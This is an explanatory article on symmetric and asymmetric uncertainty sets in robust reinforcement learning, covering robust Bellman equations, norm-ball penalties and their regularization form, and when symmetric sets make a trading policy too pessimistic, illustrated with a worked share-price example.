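# Symmetric and asymmetric uncertainty sets in robust reinforcement learning

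## What is an uncertainty set, and what makes it symmetric?

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns from experience which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary methods train the program in a single environment, usually a simulator or a model fitted to past data, and it may do badly if the real environment differs. Robust methods consider a set of environments around the training environment, called the uncertainty set, and look for the behaviour whose worst result across the set is best.

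Most uncertainty sets in use are symmetric, meaning that if they allow a certain error in the model, they also allow the opposite error. But many real errors go in only one direction. For example, a large purchase pushes a share's price up, and a program trained on historical prices has no data on the effect of its own orders. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, argue that a symmetric set makes such a program guard against price falls that its buying will not cause, which reduces its profit. However, they use "symmetric" in a technical sense that differs slightly from the everyday one, and this difference determines which sets avoid the problem.

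### Decision processes, policies and values

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s.

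A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps ahead enters the total with weight γᵗ. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance, at each step, that the process stops and pays nothing more, as Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, notes. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted total of rewards when the process starts in s and the policy chooses every action. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that total into the reward now and the value of wherever the process goes next:

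V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Only one function solves this equation in every state. A computer can find it by starting from any guess, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly using the result as the next guess. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

In practice, nobody knows P exactly. The analyst works with a nominal model, P₀, estimated from a limited number of observed transitions or taken from a simulator. A policy that is optimal for P₀ may perform poorly under models close to it. *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) notes that researchers have repeatedly seen performance deteriorate severely when the estimates were wrong.

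### The worst model in a set

An uncertainty set is the collection of transition models that the analyst regards as plausible. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives "ambiguity set" as a synonym. The robust value of a policy is its expected return under the worst model in the set, and the robust problem is to find the policy with the highest robust value. Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the decision-maker picks a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, picks the model that minimises the policy's expected return. The adversary represents this minimisation and need not be a real opponent.

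Suppose a procedure uses data to build a set that contains the true model with probability 95%. Then the best robust policy for that set achieves at least its robust value in the true environment with probability at least 95%. This guarantee does not depend on the set's shape, so it gives no reason to prefer a symmetric set to an asymmetric one that contains the true model equally often.

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs to a 1973 paper, but the modern theory starts with two papers from 2005, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the robust value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known method does it in reasonable time on every large problem. Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui avoided this by letting the adversary choose the worst next-state probabilities separately for each pair of state and action.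 A set that permits such separate choices is called (s,a)-rectangular because it is a Cartesian product with one factor per pair, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. In 2013, Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem showed that a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, is enough. Under this condition, the adversary chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the actions within a state may be linked. A set in which one unknown number governs the transitions out of two different states satisfies neither condition, because fixing the number for one state fixes it for the other.

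Rectangularity restores a Bellman equation for the worst case, and Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that no non-rectangular set does so without extra assumptions on the rewards. Rectangularity also affects how pessimistic a policy becomes, but it is separate from symmetry. It concerns how the worst cases in different states combine, whereas symmetry, in this literature, concerns the shape of the set within a single state and action.

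### Perturbations and their size

For a given state and action, the nominal model assigns a probability to each next state. A perturbation u is a list of changes to these probabilities, one for each next state. The probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the change, so the entries of u must add up to 0.

A small example will serve from here on. A trader considers an action after which a share's price will be up, flat or down.

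| Next price | Nominal probability | Value of the next state | Directional shift d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0.25 | 10 | +0.1 |
| Flat | 0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Down | 0.25 | 2 | −0.1 |

The expected next-step value under the nominal model is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 6. The example leaves out immediate rewards and discounting, so the action is worth 6. The trader also has a safe alternative worth 5.5 whatever the price does, which is 0.5 less than the risky action is worth under the nominal model. The last column shows how the trader's own buying changes the nominal probabilities. It moves 0.1 from "down" to "up", giving (0.35, 0.5, 0.15). The opposite perturbation, −d, would give (0.15, 0.5, 0.35).

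Most work bounds the perturbations with an ℓp norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value. For d, these norms are 0.2, about 0.141 and 0.1. A norm ball is the set of all perturbations whose norm is at most a chosen radius β. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, each state and action can have its own radius, for example a larger one where data are scarce.

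If the radius is too large, the ball includes impossible probabilities. In the example, no perturbation with ℓ∞ norm up to 0.25 makes a probability negative, but subtracting 0.3 from the probability of "down" leaves −0.05. Ma and Huang assume a radius small enough to avoid this. In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) ignore the constraint in practice, which they say is usual. This makes the set easy to compute with, but they concede that it may then include "absurd models" and make policies needlessly conservative.

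Given an (s,a)-rectangular set, with U(s,a) the perturbations allowed for one state and action, the robust value solves

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ min Σₛ′ u(s′) V(s′) ]

where the minimum runs over all u in U(s,a). This is the robust Bellman equation. Without its last term it would be the ordinary equation for the nominal model. The minimum is zero or negative as long as the set contains "no change", and its size is the penalty, the amount by which the worst perturbation lowers the expected next-step value. For norm balls the penalty has a simple formula. The shape of the set enters the calculation here and nowhere else.

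### What "symmetric" can mean

Three entries that sum to zero leave only two free choices, so the perturbations of the example fill a flat plane with the nominal model at the origin, and one can picture the sets. The ℓ₂ ball is a disc. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 is a regular hexagon whose six corners are d and its rearrangements, such as (0.1, −0.1, 0). The ℓ₁ ball of radius 0.2 is the very same hexagon, because among three numbers that sum to zero the largest in size always balances the other two. (With four or more next states the two balls come apart.)

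All of these sets are point-symmetric about the nominal model, meaning that whenever they contain u they also contain −u. This is because a norm gives u and −u the same size. So if a norm ball around the nominal model includes the shift that the trader expects, d, it also includes −d, in which buying makes a fall more likely.

Ma and Huang define symmetry more strictly. They call a set symmetric if every signed permutation leaves it unchanged. A signed permutation reorders the entries of a perturbation and flips the signs of any of them. They also prove that no larger group of operations leaves every ℓp ball unchanged. The main step of the proof considers the ℓ₁ ball without the sum-to-zero rule. Its corners are the points with a single entry of 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere. Any operation that leaves the ball unchanged must send corners to corners, so it can only reorder entries and flip signs.

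Only some operations in this group preserve the sum-to-zero rule. Flipping only the last sign in d, for example, gives (0.1, 0, 0.1), which adds 0.2 to the total probability. The operations that always turn valid perturbations into valid ones are the reorderings, with or without a flip of all the signs. For three next states, that is 12 of the 48 operations. Under the sum-to-zero rule, the definition therefore adds to point symmetry only the requirement that reordering a perturbation's entries doesn't change its size. An ℓp norm meets this requirement, so moving 0.1 from "flat" to "up" is as large a change as moving it from "down" to "up".

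The distinction matters for the example with which Ma and Huang motivate their own sets. They take five next states and an ℓ∞ ball of radius 2ε, for some small ε, and compare two perturbations:

- u₁ = (ε, ε, −2ε, 0, 0), which they read as the plausible upward shift after a purchase
- u₂ = (0, 0, −2ε, ε, ε), which they read as the implausible downward one

The ball must contain both u₁ and u₂ or neither. u₂ is u₁ in reverse order along the price scale, not its opposite, which would be (−ε, −ε, 2ε, 0, 0). The pair therefore shows the drawback of ignoring order and does not bear on point symmetry, since a set could contain u₁ and −u₁ but exclude u₂. The two notions are easy to confuse in the three-price example, because reversing the order of d happens to give −d.

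People also use "symmetric" to mean equal in size in all directions. Ma and Huang use the term "isotropic uncertainty" in this context. Measured by ordinary length, the disc has this property and the hexagon has it only roughly, because its corners lie 0.141 from the nominal model and the middles of its sides 0.122. Every ball is equally large in all directions when measured by its own norm, but only because that norm defines the ball.

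An ellipse shows how these meanings differ. Suppose we squeeze the disc into an ellipse that is still centred on the nominal model, with d and −d at the ends of its long axis and (0.02, −0.04, 0.02) and its opposite at the ends of its short axis. The ellipse is nearly three times as long as it is wide, so it is not the same size in all directions. It also fails the signed-permutation test, because it leaves out (0.1, −0.1, 0), a reordering of d. But it contains the opposite of every point in it, including −d. With more next states, an ellipsoid centred on the nominal model also contains the opposite of every point in it. Stretching a set can remove sideways perturbations, but keeping d while removing −d requires moving the centre or cutting the set off on one side.

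| Set, in the three-price example | Point-symmetric about the nominal model | Indifferent to the order of the next states | Equal length in all directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₂ ball (disc) | yes | yes | yes |
| ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ ball (hexagon) | yes | yes | no |
| Centred ellipsoid (ellipse) | yes | no | no |
| Contamination set (triangle) | no | no | no |

The last row describes an R-contamination set, which is not a norm ball. It contains every mixture of the nominal model, with weight 1 − R, and an arbitrary distribution, with weight R. With three next states the set is a triangle, although Ma and Huang describe it as a sphere around the nominal model. If R = 0.2 and the arbitrary distribution always gives "down", the probabilities become (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The opposite perturbation would give (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), which is outside the set because "down" always keeps at least 0.8 of its nominal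 0.25, or 0.2. Sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one distribution lies from another, can be asymmetric in the same way. The divergence from the nominal model is about 0.054 for (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and about 0.072 for (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), so a limit of 0.06 admits the first and excludes the second. Asymmetric sets are therefore not unusual, but in these two the asymmetry comes from the nominal probabilities and the formula, not from which way the real environment is likely to move.

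### Transitions and observations

All the sets above perturb transitions, so the world behaves differently from the model, but the agent still sees correctly what happened. Other work in robust reinforcement learning perturbs the observations instead, as when a faulty sensor or an attacker alters what the agent sees. In the example, perturbing a transition changes the chance that the price falls, while perturbing an observation leaves that chance at 0.25 but may show the trader a flat price after a fall. Changes to observations need not sum to zero, because observations are measurements and not probabilities. A norm ball can bound the perturbations in either setting, but around an observation it allows a reading to be too high or equally too low.

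## How does a norm ball turn into a penalty?

For a norm ball, the penalty equals the radius times a measure of how spread out the next states' values are. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (Kumar, Levy and colleagues, 2022) derives this formula for perturbations that sum to zero.

### Deriving the formula

For a fixed state and action, let v be the vector of next-state values and let u be a perturbation in the ℓp ball of radius β. The perturbation changes the expected next-step value by Σ u(s′)v(s′), and the worst-case u minimizes this sum.

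Because the entries of u sum to zero, subtracting the same number m from every value makes no difference:

Σ u(s′) v(s′) = Σ u(s′) (v(s′) − m)

Hölder's inequality then limits the size of the right-hand side. For any two lists of numbers, the sum of their products is at most the ℓp norm of the first times the ℓq norm of the second, provided that 1/p + 1/q = 1. So p = 1 goes with q = ∞, p = 2 with q = 2, and p = ∞ with q = 1. The loss is therefore at most β‖v − m‖q, where v − m means that m is subtracted from every entry. This holds for every m, so the tightest bound uses the m that makes the norm smallest:

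loss ≤ β κ_q(v), where κ_q(v) = min over m of ‖v − m‖q

It remains to show that some perturbation in the ball causes a loss this large. Kumar and colleagues use Lagrange multipliers, which are numbers that put a price on breaking a constraint. They use λ for the sum-to-zero condition and μ for the limit on size. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each entry of u must vanish:

v(s′) + λ + μp |u(s′)|^(p−1) sign(u(s′)) = 0

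Write m for −λ. The equation makes the sign of u(s′) opposite to that of v(s′) − m, and makes its size proportional to |v(s′) − m|^(q−1), because 1/(p−1) equals q − 1. In other words, the worst perturbation takes probability from next states worth more than m and gives it to those worth less. Its entries sum to zero only if

Σ sign(v(s′) − m) |v(s′) − m|^(q−1) = 0

which is also the condition for m to minimise ‖v − m‖q. So the multiplier for the sum-to-zero condition is, up to its sign, the same m that gives the tightest bound. For this u, Hölder's inequality holds with equality and the loss is βκ_q(v). (The derivatives require p strictly between 1 and ∞, but one can check the two end cases directly.)

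The penalty is thus βκ_q(v), and the robust Bellman equation no longer contains a minimum:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) − γ β(s,a) κ_q(V) + γ Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

### The three common cases

| Ball | Best m | Penalty | Worst perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ₁ | midpoint of the highest and lowest values | β × half the range of v | moves β/2 from the best next state to the worst |
| ℓ₂ | mean | β × Euclidean distance of v from its mean | changes each probability in proportion to the value's distance from the mean |
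| ℓ∞ | median | β × summed distance of the values from the median | takes β from each state above the median and adds β to each state below it |

In the ℓ∞ case, any remainder goes to the states whose value is the median. For p other than these three, m can be found by binary search between the lowest and highest values.

In the share-price example, v is (10, 6, 2), so the midpoint, the mean and the median are all 6. Half the range is 4, the Euclidean distance from the mean is √(16 + 0 + 16), or about 5.66, and the summed distance from the median is 8. The smallest balls that contain the expected shift d have radii 0.2, 0.141 and 0.1. Multiplying gives the same penalty each time:

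- ℓ₁: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- ℓ₂: 0.141 × 5.66 = 0.8
- ℓ∞: 0.1 × 8 = 0.8

All three balls also have the same worst perturbation, −d, which moves 0.1 from "up" to "down". The ℓ₂ disc is larger than the hexagon of the other two balls, but it touches the hexagon at the corner −d, where the minimum lies. The risky action has a robust value of 6 − 0.8 = 5.2, below the safe alternative's 5.5, so a robust trader declines it.

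### How the number of next states matters

The three balls agree only because the example is so small. Take ten equally likely next states instead, five worth 10 and five worth 2. The expected value is still 6, and every value still lies 4 from the middle. If we keep the same radii, the penalties become

- ℓ₁: 0.2 × 4 = 0.8
- ℓ₂: 0.141 × √160 ≈ 1.79
- ℓ∞: 0.1 × 40 = 4.0

The ℓ₁ norm limits the total probability that moves, so a radius of 0.2 allows 0.1 to move however many states there are. The ℓ∞ norm limits only the change in each probability. With ten states, the worst perturbation can take 0.1 from each of the five good states, which leaves them with no probability. The robust value is then 2, the lowest value of any next state. The ℓ₂ ball lies in between, and its worst perturbation takes about 0.045 from each good state, or 0.22 in total.

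If half the states are worth 10 and half are worth 2, then while the formula applies, the ℓ₂ penalty grows with the square root of the number of states and the ℓ∞ penalty grows linearly with the number of states. Unless the radius shrinks to compensate, an analyst who divides the same price range into finer steps therefore makes the policy more cautious without learning anything new about the market.

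### Why the penalty ignores direction

Replacing v by −v does not change the penalty, because κ_q(−v) = κ_q(v). The norm of −v − m equals the norm of v + m, and since m can be any number, the smallest value is the same in both cases. Adding a constant to every value doesn't change κ_q either, since shifting m by the same constant cancels it. The penalty therefore measures how far apart the values are, regardless of which states have the high ones.

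A short seller, unlike our trader, has sold borrowed shares and profits if the price falls. If "up", "flat" and "down" are worth 2, 6 and 10 to the short seller, the penalty is again 0.8. The worst perturbation, which was −d for our trader, is now d, the rise that buying actually causes. The same penalty therefore protects the short seller from a likely loss and our trader from an unlikely one.

This evenness comes from point symmetry. For any uncertainty set, the worst loss under −v equals the best gain under v. If the set is point-symmetric, the best gain under v also equals the worst loss under v. Kumar and colleagues apply this equality to exploration. Some learning algorithms, such as UCRL, explore by planning for the best model in a set, which leads them to try actions whose results are uncertain. For a norm ball, the same formula gives this best-case value if the penalty is added instead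 of subtracted. In the example, the most optimistic value is 6.8 and the most pessimistic is 5.2. Sets without point symmetry can have unequal gains and losses, which makes one-sided protection possible.

κ_q does not depend on the nominal probabilities either. Kumar and colleagues call it the "q-variance", but it weights every next state equally, so even for q = 2 it is not the variance of the next-step value under the nominal model. If the nominal probabilities in the example were (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), the expected value would rise to 7.6, but the penalty would stay at 0.8.

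The direction of the worst perturbation also depends only on v. The 2023 paper on policy gradients by Kumar and colleagues calls this a "rank-one perturbation", meaning that the changes for every state and action are multiples of the same list of numbers. With these balls, an analyst can give buying a larger radius than selling, but cannot choose the direction of either disturbance, because the worst case after both actions shifts probability towards the same low-value states.

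### Robustness as regularization

Regularization means adding a term, called a penalty, to an objective to discourage certain solutions. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) proved in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* that the robust value of a policy over a set of models equals its value under the nominal model alone minus a suitable regularizer. Statistical learning theory already had results of this kind, as *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes, but reinforcement learning had few.

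Derman and colleagues began with uncertain rewards and known transitions. If the errors in a state's rewards lie in an ℓ₂ ball of radius α, the regularizer is α times the ℓ₂ norm of the action probabilities in that state. This norm is smallest when the policy gives all actions equal probability. Many algorithms reward randomness in a policy to encourage exploration, and this result explains why doing so can also protect against errors in the reward. When transitions are uncertain too, the regularizer depends on the value function as well as the policy, which is why Derman and colleagues call these problems "twice regularized".

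Their version for transitions wrongly let the perturbations range over a full ball, without requiring the entries to sum to zero. The penalty is then β‖v‖, which amounts to fixing m at 0 instead of choosing the best m. For the risky action in the example, the ℓ₂ penalty would be 0.141 × 11.8, or about 1.67, more than twice the correct figure. The worst perturbation lowers all three probabilities, so they sum to only 0.785. Adding 100 to every value would raise the penalty to about 26, even though this should not affect the choice between actions.

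This larger set may also keep repeated updates from converging, because a step may multiply errors by more than γ when the total probability can exceed 1. Derman and colleagues avoided this by limiting the radius. An ℓ₂ perturbation of size β can add at most β√S to the total, where S is the number of states, so they required γ(1 + β√S) < 1, along with a second condition. For three states and γ = 0.9, this caps the radius at about 0.064, less than half of what the example needs to include d. Kumar and colleagues did not need this cap because they imposed the sum-to-zero condition, which replaces ‖v‖ with κ_q(v).

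Under s-rectangularity, a single radius covers all the actions in a state, and Kumar and colleagues show that the penalty becomes βκ_q(v) times the ℓq norm of the action probabilities. With an ℓ₂ ball, choosing two actions equally often reduces the penalty to about 71% of its value for a single action, because the two actions share a fixed perturbation budget. The best robust policy may therefore mix actions, whereas under (s,a)-rectangularity there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

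### Why the formula made norm balls popular

Without a formula, a robust update has to solve a minimisation problem for each state and action, and planning repeats the update many times. Ease of computation had already influenced which sets people studied. In *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022) say the ℓ₁ set is the most widely studied because its minimisation problem can be solved by linear programming, a standard optimisation method.

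Derman and colleagues timed both approaches on a 5 × 5 grid in which an agent looks for a rewarding square. Evaluating one fixed policy took 54.8 seconds when they solved the minimisation problems and 0.02 seconds with the regularizer, and both gave the same values. Evaluation without robustness took 0.008 seconds. Finding a good policy took about 100 to 119 seconds with the minimisation and 0.03 seconds with the regularizer.

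The 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues reports similar gaps on randomly generated problems:

| Method, (s,a)-rectangular sets | Time relative to ordinary planning |
| --- | --- |
| ℓ₁ by linear programming, 10 states | 1,438 |
| ℓ₁ by linear programming, 100 states | 16,714 |
| ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ by formula, 10 to 100 states | 1.4 to 1.9 |
| ℓ₅ or ℓ₁₀ by binary search, 10 to 100 states | 3.3 to 5.6 |

These figures come from only a few runs, and the linear programs used a general-purpose routine from the Python library SciPy. Faster algorithms for ℓ₁ sets already existed and would probably have narrowed the gap. But the formula's running time hardly depends on such details, because finding κ_q takes only one pass through the values (or a sort), and the same κ_q applies to every state and action.

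The formula also helps when the program has no transition model and learns from samples. It can estimate the ℓ₁ penalty from a running maximum and minimum, and the ℓ₂ penalty from a running mean and mean square. Kumar and colleagues (2023) find that, for methods that improve a policy in small steps, a robust step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one, whereas general convex optimisation multiplies the computation by roughly the square of the number of states. More recent work still relies on these results. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) requires a set whose robust value a program can compute efficiently, and lists ℓp balls among its examples.

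These are good reasons for using a norm ball, but none of them concerns whether real errors are equally likely in both directions.

### When the ball leaves the valid distributions

The derivation does nothing to exclude the negative probabilities that a ball contains when its radius is too large. Kumar and colleagues assume in their 2022 paper that the radius is "small enough" and give no number. The limit follows from the largest amount by which a perturbation in the ball can lower a single probability. If p_min is the smallest nominal probability and S is the number of next states, every model in the ball is valid when

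- ℓ₁: β ≤ 2 p_min
- ℓ₂: β ≤ p_min √(S/(S − 1))
- ℓ∞: β ≤ p_min

In the share-price example p_min is 0.25, so the radii of 0.2, 0.141 and 0.1 are below their limits of 0.5, about 0.306 and 0.25. The formula can remain exact beyond these limits if the worst perturbation still gives a valid distribution. With ten equally likely states, the ℓ₂ limit is about 0.105, so a ball of radius 0.141 contains some invalid distributions. But the worst perturbation lowers no probability by more than 0.045, so the penalty of 1.79 is still correct.

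Now suppose that a rise is rare and the nominal probabilities are (0.05, 0.7, 0.25). The expected value is 5.2. The formula still subtracts 0.8, which corresponds to moving 0.1 from "up" to "down", but "up" has a probability of only 0.05. In the worst valid distribution in the same ℓ∞ ball, "up" and "flat" each lose 0.05 and "down" gains 0.1. This lowers the expected value by 0.6, so the formula overstates the penalty by a third.

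Adding impossible models to the set can only lower the minimum, so if the computation converges, its answer is still a lower bound on the true robust value, though a needlessly low one. But convergence is no longer certain. Each update multiplies the largest error by at most γ times the sum of the absolute values of the probabilities. This sum is 1 for a valid distribution, but 1.1 if the negative entries add up to −0.05. With γ = 0.95, the product is then 1.045, which is above 1, so the usual proof of convergence no longer works.

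Large problems reach this limit easily, since most probabilities are small when there are many next states. The timing runs of Kumar and colleagues use a radius of 0.1 with up to 100 states, and at 100 states the average nominal probability is 0.01. An ℓ∞ perturbation can then subtract 0.1 from the probabilities of 50 states, a total of 5, although all the probabilities add up to only 1. This hardly affects a comparison of running times, but the computed values don't describe any possible environment.

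No positive radius satisfies the limits above when some transitions are impossible, as in a grid where the agent moves one square at a time and the nominal model gives every distant square probability zero. Without correction, the formula penalises the agent for the chance of jumping to the worst square on the grid. Kumar and colleagues correct this by allowing perturbations only among possible next states and computing κ_q from only those states' values. Small positive probabilities remain a problem. A next state with probability 0.001 still limits the ℓ∞ radius to 0.001, and an analyst who wants a larger radius must either accept an exaggerated penalty or add the non-negativity constraints and give up the simple formula.

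## When does symmetry make a policy too pessimistic?

A point-symmetric set may have to include implausible perturbations. Because the robust value depends only on the worst perturbation in the set, an implausible one lowers it only if it is the worst. Even then, the lower value hurts the trader only if it leads to a different action.

### Which perturbations matter

Ma and Huang explain the first condition with a very small set. Let u₀ be the perturbation that trading really causes. If the set contains only u₀, solving the robust problem amounts to training in the real market. Adding a second perturbation, u₁, leaves the robust value unchanged if u₀ is the worse of the two, but if u₁ is worse, the robust value falls below what the policy will really earn.

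Grand-Clément proves that every compact set (one that is bounded and includes its boundary) has a worst-case model, and that it can have more than one. Suppose the values of "up", "flat" and "down" are (10, 6, 6). The worst loss in the hexagon is then 0.4, and moving 0.1 from "up" to either "flat" or "down" causes it. Excluding only the move to "down" doesn't raise the robust value, because the move to "flat" causes the same loss. So removing perturbations raises the robust value only if it removes all of the worst ones and leaves none arbitrarily close to them.

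With an (s,a)-rectangular set, the same test applies to each state and action of a longer problem. If the smaller set still contains a worst perturbation for every state and action, the original set's robust values also solve the robust Bellman equation for the smaller set. That equation has only one solution, so the robust values don't change.

The amount removed is therefore a poor guide to the effect. In the share-price example, with values (10, 6, 2), the worst perturbation is −d, at one corner of the hexagon. If we remove the most harmful tenth of the hexagon's area, the tip around that corner, the robust value of buying rises from 5.2 to 5.51, just above the safe alternative's 5.5. If we instead keep that tip and remove the rest, the robust value stays at 5.2. *Which Directions Matter?* (2026) starts from a similar observation about robust optimisation in general, that models often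 include large families of perturbation directions but only a few of those directions influence the solution.

Ma and Huang concede that neither their own sets nor the standard ones can rule out an overly conservative worst case. Their intuition is that a smaller set is less likely to contain one. This is reasonable if the analyst shrinks the set by removing the points that give low values, but a set can also become much smaller without losing its worst point.

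### The same shift for two traders

The trader in the example gains when the price rises, and buying causes the shift d, so buying is really worth 0.35 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.15 × 2 = 6.8. But its robust value is only 5.2, so a robust trader takes the safe 5.5, which is 1.3 less than buying is worth. A trader who ignored uncertainty would compare 6 with 5.5 and buy.

A second trader is splitting a large order into parts and must buy the rest at the next price. Like the short seller, this trader prefers a low price, so the values are (2, 6, 10). The shift d therefore lowers the value of buying from 6 to 5.2, which is its robust value.

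| | Gains from a rise (10, 6, 2) | Must buy more (2, 6, 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal value of buying | 6 | 6 |
| Robust value of buying | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Real value of buying, after the shift d | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Safe alternative | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Loss from the robust choice | 1.3 | 0 |
| Loss from the nominal choice | 0 | 0.3 |

For the second trader, the implausible perturbation −d would raise the value of buying to 6.8. It is in the set but is never the worst case, so removing it would change nothing. Symmetry therefore doesn't make this trader's policy too pessimistic, and the ball prevents a loss of 0.3.

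This weakens the usual argument from market impact, the effect of a trader's own orders on the price. Ma and Huang say market impact can significantly degrade a policy's performance. When it does, the real shift is on the harmful side of the set. The opposite shift would help the trader, so it cannot be what makes the policy too cautious. Their complaint about implausible opposites applies when market impact helps the trader, as when a purchase raises the value of shares already held.

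In engineering problems, uncertain quantities often do harm in only one direction, so a symmetric set makes the policy no more pessimistic. *Benders Decomposition with Partial Non-Anticipativity Relaxation for Multi-Stage Stochastic Clean Energy Transition* (2026) plans energy investments under uncertain demand, renewable generation and coefficients of performance (the heat a device delivers per unit of electricity). The uncertainty set is a box in which each quantity can lie equally far above or below its forecast. Only high demand, low generation and low performance make it harder to meet demand, so the corner that combines them is the worst case for every plan. Removing the half of the box where demand is below forecast would therefore not change the chosen investments.

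The excess pessimism is the difference between the real outcome and the worst case in the set, which is 6.8 − 5.2 = 1.6 for the first trader and zero for the second. The same quantity appears in a theorem in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which compares two methods for one-off decisions. Distributionally robust optimisation plans for the worst distribution in a ball around the data. Robust satisficing fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast the loss can grow beyond it as the distribution moves away from the data. If the analyst knows the direction of a shift, guesses its size, and tunes both methods to that guess, then the penalty for robust optimisation exceeds the penalty for robust satisficing, up to sampling error, by at least the gap between the worst loss in the ball and the loss under the guessed shift.

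The ball isn't always the worse choice when the direction is known, because the theorem concerns only the penalty. If the guessed size is at least the true size, the ball contains the real distribution, and the other part of its error bound, which measures sensitivity to the shift, is zero. If the analyst knows only the size of the shift, Li and colleagues' bound is smaller for the ball. These are upper bounds on the error, so a method with a smaller bound may still do worse in a particular case.

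A smaller radius would help the first trader but harm the second. Buying beats the safe alternative if the penalty is below 0.5, which for the ℓ₁ ball means a radius below 0.125. With a radius of 0.12, both traders compute a robust value of 5.52 and buy. The first gets 6.8, but the second gets 5.2, less than the safe alternative would have paid. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) describes this trade-off in robot control, where a large ℓp set can produce an over-conservative policy and a small one a risky policy. No radius suits both traders in the share-price example, because they face the same penalty but their correct decisions are opposite.

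### When a lower value changes the decision

The first trader chooses wrongly because the ball lowers the value of buying but not the value of the safe alternative. If it lowered both by 0.8, the trader would compare 5.2 with 4.7 and correctly buy. The estimate of 5.2 would still be too low, but that wouldn't change the decision. The same holds over many steps because, as Grand-Clément notes, adding a constant to every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

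For norm balls, only the radius β in the penalty βκ_q(V) can differ between states and actions. If the analyst uses one radius throughout, the penalty is the same everywhere. The robust values are then the ordinary optimal values minus a constant, because subtracting a constant from V doesn't change κ_q(V). As long as the simple formula applies and the set is (s,a)-rectangular, the optimal policies are exactly those of the nominal model, however large the penalty, so the ball lowers the predicted values without making the policy safer or more cautious.

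A ball changes decisions only when the penalty differs between actions. This happens when the analyst gives actions different radii or restricts perturbations to the next states each action can reach, both of which are sensible. For example, an analyst might give buying a positive radius, because buying moves the market, and holding cash a radius of zero. The whole penalty then falls on buying. If the real effect of buying is favourable, the ball discourages an action whose value the nominal model already underestimates.

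R-contamination sets, which mix the nominal model with an arbitrary distribution of weight R, show how too even a penalty can leave a policy unprotected. The worst arbitrary distribution always leads to the worst state in the whole environment. The robust Bellman equation for the best policy becomes

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ(1 − R) Σₛ′ P₀(s′|s,a) V(s′) ] + γR min V

The last term is the same in every state, so it cannot affect which policy is best. The rest is an ordinary decision problem with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − R), so the policy becomes more short-sighted but doesn't learn which states are dangerous.

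*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports tests on a standard task in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff while disturbances alter its actions. An agent trained with an R-contamination set failed to learn a safe route. The paper attributes this to implausible transitions in the set, which led the agent to overestimate danger throughout the environment instead of near the cliff. Agents trained with a set that excluded such transitions chose safer routes. Symmetry didn't cause the failure, since R-contamination sets are not point-symmetric, but the result shows that an implausible worst case can also make a policy too bold.

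Increasing the penalty can also change the best choice abruptly. Li and colleagues use a small example in which one chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of |1 − xz|. In the data, z is always 1, so the best choice is x = 1, with no loss. If the distribution of z can move by an average distance of up to r, the worst-case loss is 1 − (1 − r)x. For any r below 1, the best choice is still x = 1, and increasing r only raises its worst-case loss, which equals r. Once r exceeds 1, the best choice jumps to x = 0, where the loss is 1 whatever the value of z.

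### How the penalty accumulates

The robust Bellman equation subtracts γ times the penalty at every step, so the penalties add up over a long task. With γ = 0.9, a constant penalty of 0.8 lowers the value by 0.72 for the first step, 0.9 × 0.72 for the second, and so on, for a total of 0.72/(1 − 0.9) = 7.2. With γ = 0.99, the total is 79.2.

Suppose the market pays the trader 4.5 after a rise, 0.5 when the price is flat and −3.5 after a fall, and the next price always has the example's nominal probabilities. The values of the three next states still differ by 4 at each step, so the penalty is 0.8 in every period. Starting from a flat price, staying in the market forever is worth 5 under the nominal model but 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 under the ball.

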